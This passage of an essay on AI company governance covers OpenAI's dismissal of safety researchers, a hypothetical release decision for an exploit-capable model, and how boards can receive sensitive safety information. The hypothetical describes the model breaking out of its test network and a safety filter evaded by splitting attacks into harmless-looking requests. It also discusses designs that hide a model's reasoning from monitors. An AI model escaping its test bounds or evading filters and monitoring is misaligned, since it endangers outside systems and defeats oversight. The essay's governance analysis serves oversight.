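In September OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Balesni and Korbak said that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason. OpenAI said that it had not approved Signal, but that their use of it was not the only reason. Korbak called disappearing messages basic security practice. Ilya Sutskever had also sent his memo about Sam Altman in a disappearing email, so using such a feature doesn't by itself show what someone was hiding or from whom.

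Wang said OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the newspaper that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI says it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The leaders may have good evidence that they do not want to publish. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of which information they had mishandled, so an outsider cannot tell who is right.

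OpenAI asked for the phones openly and so avoided Hewlett-Packard's worst mistake. But an employee cannot easily refuse a request from the company's security staff, and the published accounts mention no independent technician or limit on what the staff could read. OpenAI could dismiss the researchers within about a week, whereas most boards cannot dismiss a director.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* also mentions the recent arrest of a person accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. If that allegation is true, choosing trustworthy directors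 would not have kept those discussions secret.

The dismissals may make it harder for OpenAI's directors to learn about problems. Korbak said colleagues were now afraid to speak to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a grievance against OpenAI, but the fear they describe is easy to believe. The Accord's committee will depend on auditors, who in turn depend on employees being willing to talk. Companies need to tell staff in writing what they may discuss with an auditor and which app to use.

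### A release decision

Suppose an AI company has built a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company and the figures in this example are invented, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra's abilities in nearly the same terms and places the model at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's risk framework.

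The company's managers want to release the model next month. The board has nine members, two of them executives. Another member is a partner in a fund that also owns shares in a competitor.

The company requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 10 of 20 simulated attacks, and this one succeeded in 14. During one test it broke into a computer outside the test network. The company has added a filter that blocks 98 per cent of attempts to use the model for an attack, but testers can sometimes get past it by dividing an attack into small requests that look harmless. The head of testing wants to delay the release by six weeks.

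Directors who get only a short summary might learn just that the filter blocks 98 per cent of attempts. But if every attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting through at least once. The directors therefore need to ask whether the company notices repeated attempts and closes the account, which they can do without reading a request that worked.

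Most of the safety information divides into a finding that directors can use and a method that a competitor or an attacker can use.

| Information | Why directors might need it | How an outsider could use it | What directors could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results against thresholds | To judge how dangerous the model is | To learn how capable it is | All the results |
| Incidents | To see whether the company can control it | To embarrass the company or copy the break-in | What happened, why, and whether it could recur |
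| Gaps in the safeguards | To decide whether release is safe | To get past the filter | The kind of gap, its success rate and the repair date |
| Dissent | To hear what managers may play down | To embarrass the company | The objection in the dissenter's own words |
| Model design | To know whether staff can monitor the model | To build a similar model | An independent expert's findings on monitoring |
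| Training methods | To find out whether training caused the bad behaviour | To copy the training | The likely cause and proposed remedy |
| Exploit details | To know how much harm an attack could do | To attack systems immediately | The number and severity of flaws, and whether the company has warned the software's makers |

The gaps, the model's design and its training methods are the hardest to handle, because a director could need the same facts that would help an outsider. Balesni's proposal shows why. A competitor would value details of a design that lets a model reason without writing down its steps, but directors could need those details too, because the design could leave staff unable to see what the model is planning. If the board refused all information about design, it could approve a model without knowing that the company had lost one of its main ways of supervising it.

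Giving everything to all nine directors means that everyone who votes knows the facts. It also raises the risk of a leak, by an amount that depends on how many people already know the information. In the earlier illustration, each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year. If 200 employees know the test results, the chance of a leak is already about 87 per cent, and telling nine directors raises it to 88. If only five engineers know how an exploit works, telling nine directors raises the chance from about 5 per cent to 13. The 1 per cent figure is arbitrary, but the comparison suggests that secrecy is a poor reason for withholding from directors facts that hundreds of employees know.

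The director who is a partner at the fund is a larger problem than the other eight, because his fund may be entitled to the information he receives. The board should openly ask him to stay out of the whole decision, and it should not send him any papers on it.

The board could instead give the details to a committee of three independent directors who have no ties to competitors, and let it hire two outside technical advisers. The advisers would examine the design and the exploits on the company's premises and explain to the committee what their findings mean for the release. In this case they could confirm that the filter fails when someone splits an attack into parts, and test whether the proposed repair works. The committee would also meet the head of testing without managers present.

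The other directors would receive the test results, the dissent and the committee's recommendation. They would have to trust their colleagues on the rest of the information, much as a foreign owner's representatives do when a defence contractor discusses classified work. The committee should have the power to stop the release itself, as OpenAI's does, because the other directors could otherwise outvote it without having seen all the information it saw.

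The advisers could leak too. Anyone qualified may have worked for another AI company or hope to later, so the contract should restrict such work for a time. Even counting both advisers, the exploit details would reach only five new people, which would lower the chance of a leak in the illustration from 13 per cent to just under 10 per cent.

Alternatively, a company could share the details only with directors who have government security clearances. The background checks could uncover foreign contacts or financial problems that a director had concealed from the company. Clearance would also let officials share classified intelligence about who might use the model for an attack. But most of a company's test results are not classified, so clearance alone would not make it a crime to leak them. A cleared director could still have a close friend at a competitor, and the government would have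 to agree to investigate the directors.

Having directors with security clearances would also give the government more influence over who oversees the company. Trump's lobbying of Nvidia's directors over their choice of chief executive shows how readily a president may use such influence. The committee with advisers looks best for this decision. One of its members could hold a clearance in case officials need to share classified information with the company, but the release should not depend on it.

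Given these facts, the committee would probably postpone a general release until the company had repaired the filter and the advisers had retested it. It could reach that decision without any director seeing the model's design, the exploit code or the requests that defeated the filter.

### Could managers use secrecy to starve the board?

One objection to restricting what directors see is that managers would decide what is too secret for them. A chief executive who wants to release a model could call an unfavorable safety result a trade secret, and a director who had never seen the result could not dispute that. OpenAI's directors were already complaining about missing information in 2023.

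Outside evaluators have recently faced such limits. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them, because it thought those were especially likely to leak. METR said that OpenAI had removed some findings from what METR could share about a trial in which its researchers worked inside the company. Both companies may have had sound commercial reasons, but a board committee that relied on the same evaluators could miss whatever they do not know or may not disclose.

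The board, not the managers, should decide openly which information only its committee will see, as Delaware law normally expects. The committee's advisers should be able to look at anything, including the design. Managers who give a written reason could ask the advisers to leave a detail out of their report, but the committee would decide.

Advisers can still miss things nobody tells them about, so the committee also needs to hear from employees. The quarterly reports SB 53 requires will help, at least where staff trust the anonymous channel. Balesni said he had discussed his proposal with a member of OpenAI's board, and companies should expressly allow such conversations.

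The committee should also know who writes the reports it receives. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If a company makes such a change, it should tell its directors before they read about it in a newspaper.

Some people doubt that even well-informed directors will stand up to managers. After Anthropic's share sale, its founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's public benefit trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds that the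 trust will be able to appoint the seventh, potentially decisive director only with the consent of a committee the founders are likely to control. If so, the founders will have some say over the directors who are supposed to check them.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that overseers need the power to bind the company, control over their own membership and published decisions. Both belong to the body they recommend as a model, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. A release committee could publish its decision, the main reason for it and the kinds of information it had not seen, even though it could not publish everything. OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026), and it did so without publishing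 the model's design.

A company can also discourage managers from withholding information from the committee by requiring the committee's consent before a release. If managers withhold an important test result, the committee can refuse consent until it receives the result, and the delay gives competitors time to gain ground. This works only when the directors can tell that something is missing, so the committee should have a fixed list of the tests and incident reports it expects for every model. Its advisers should check the list against the company's own records.
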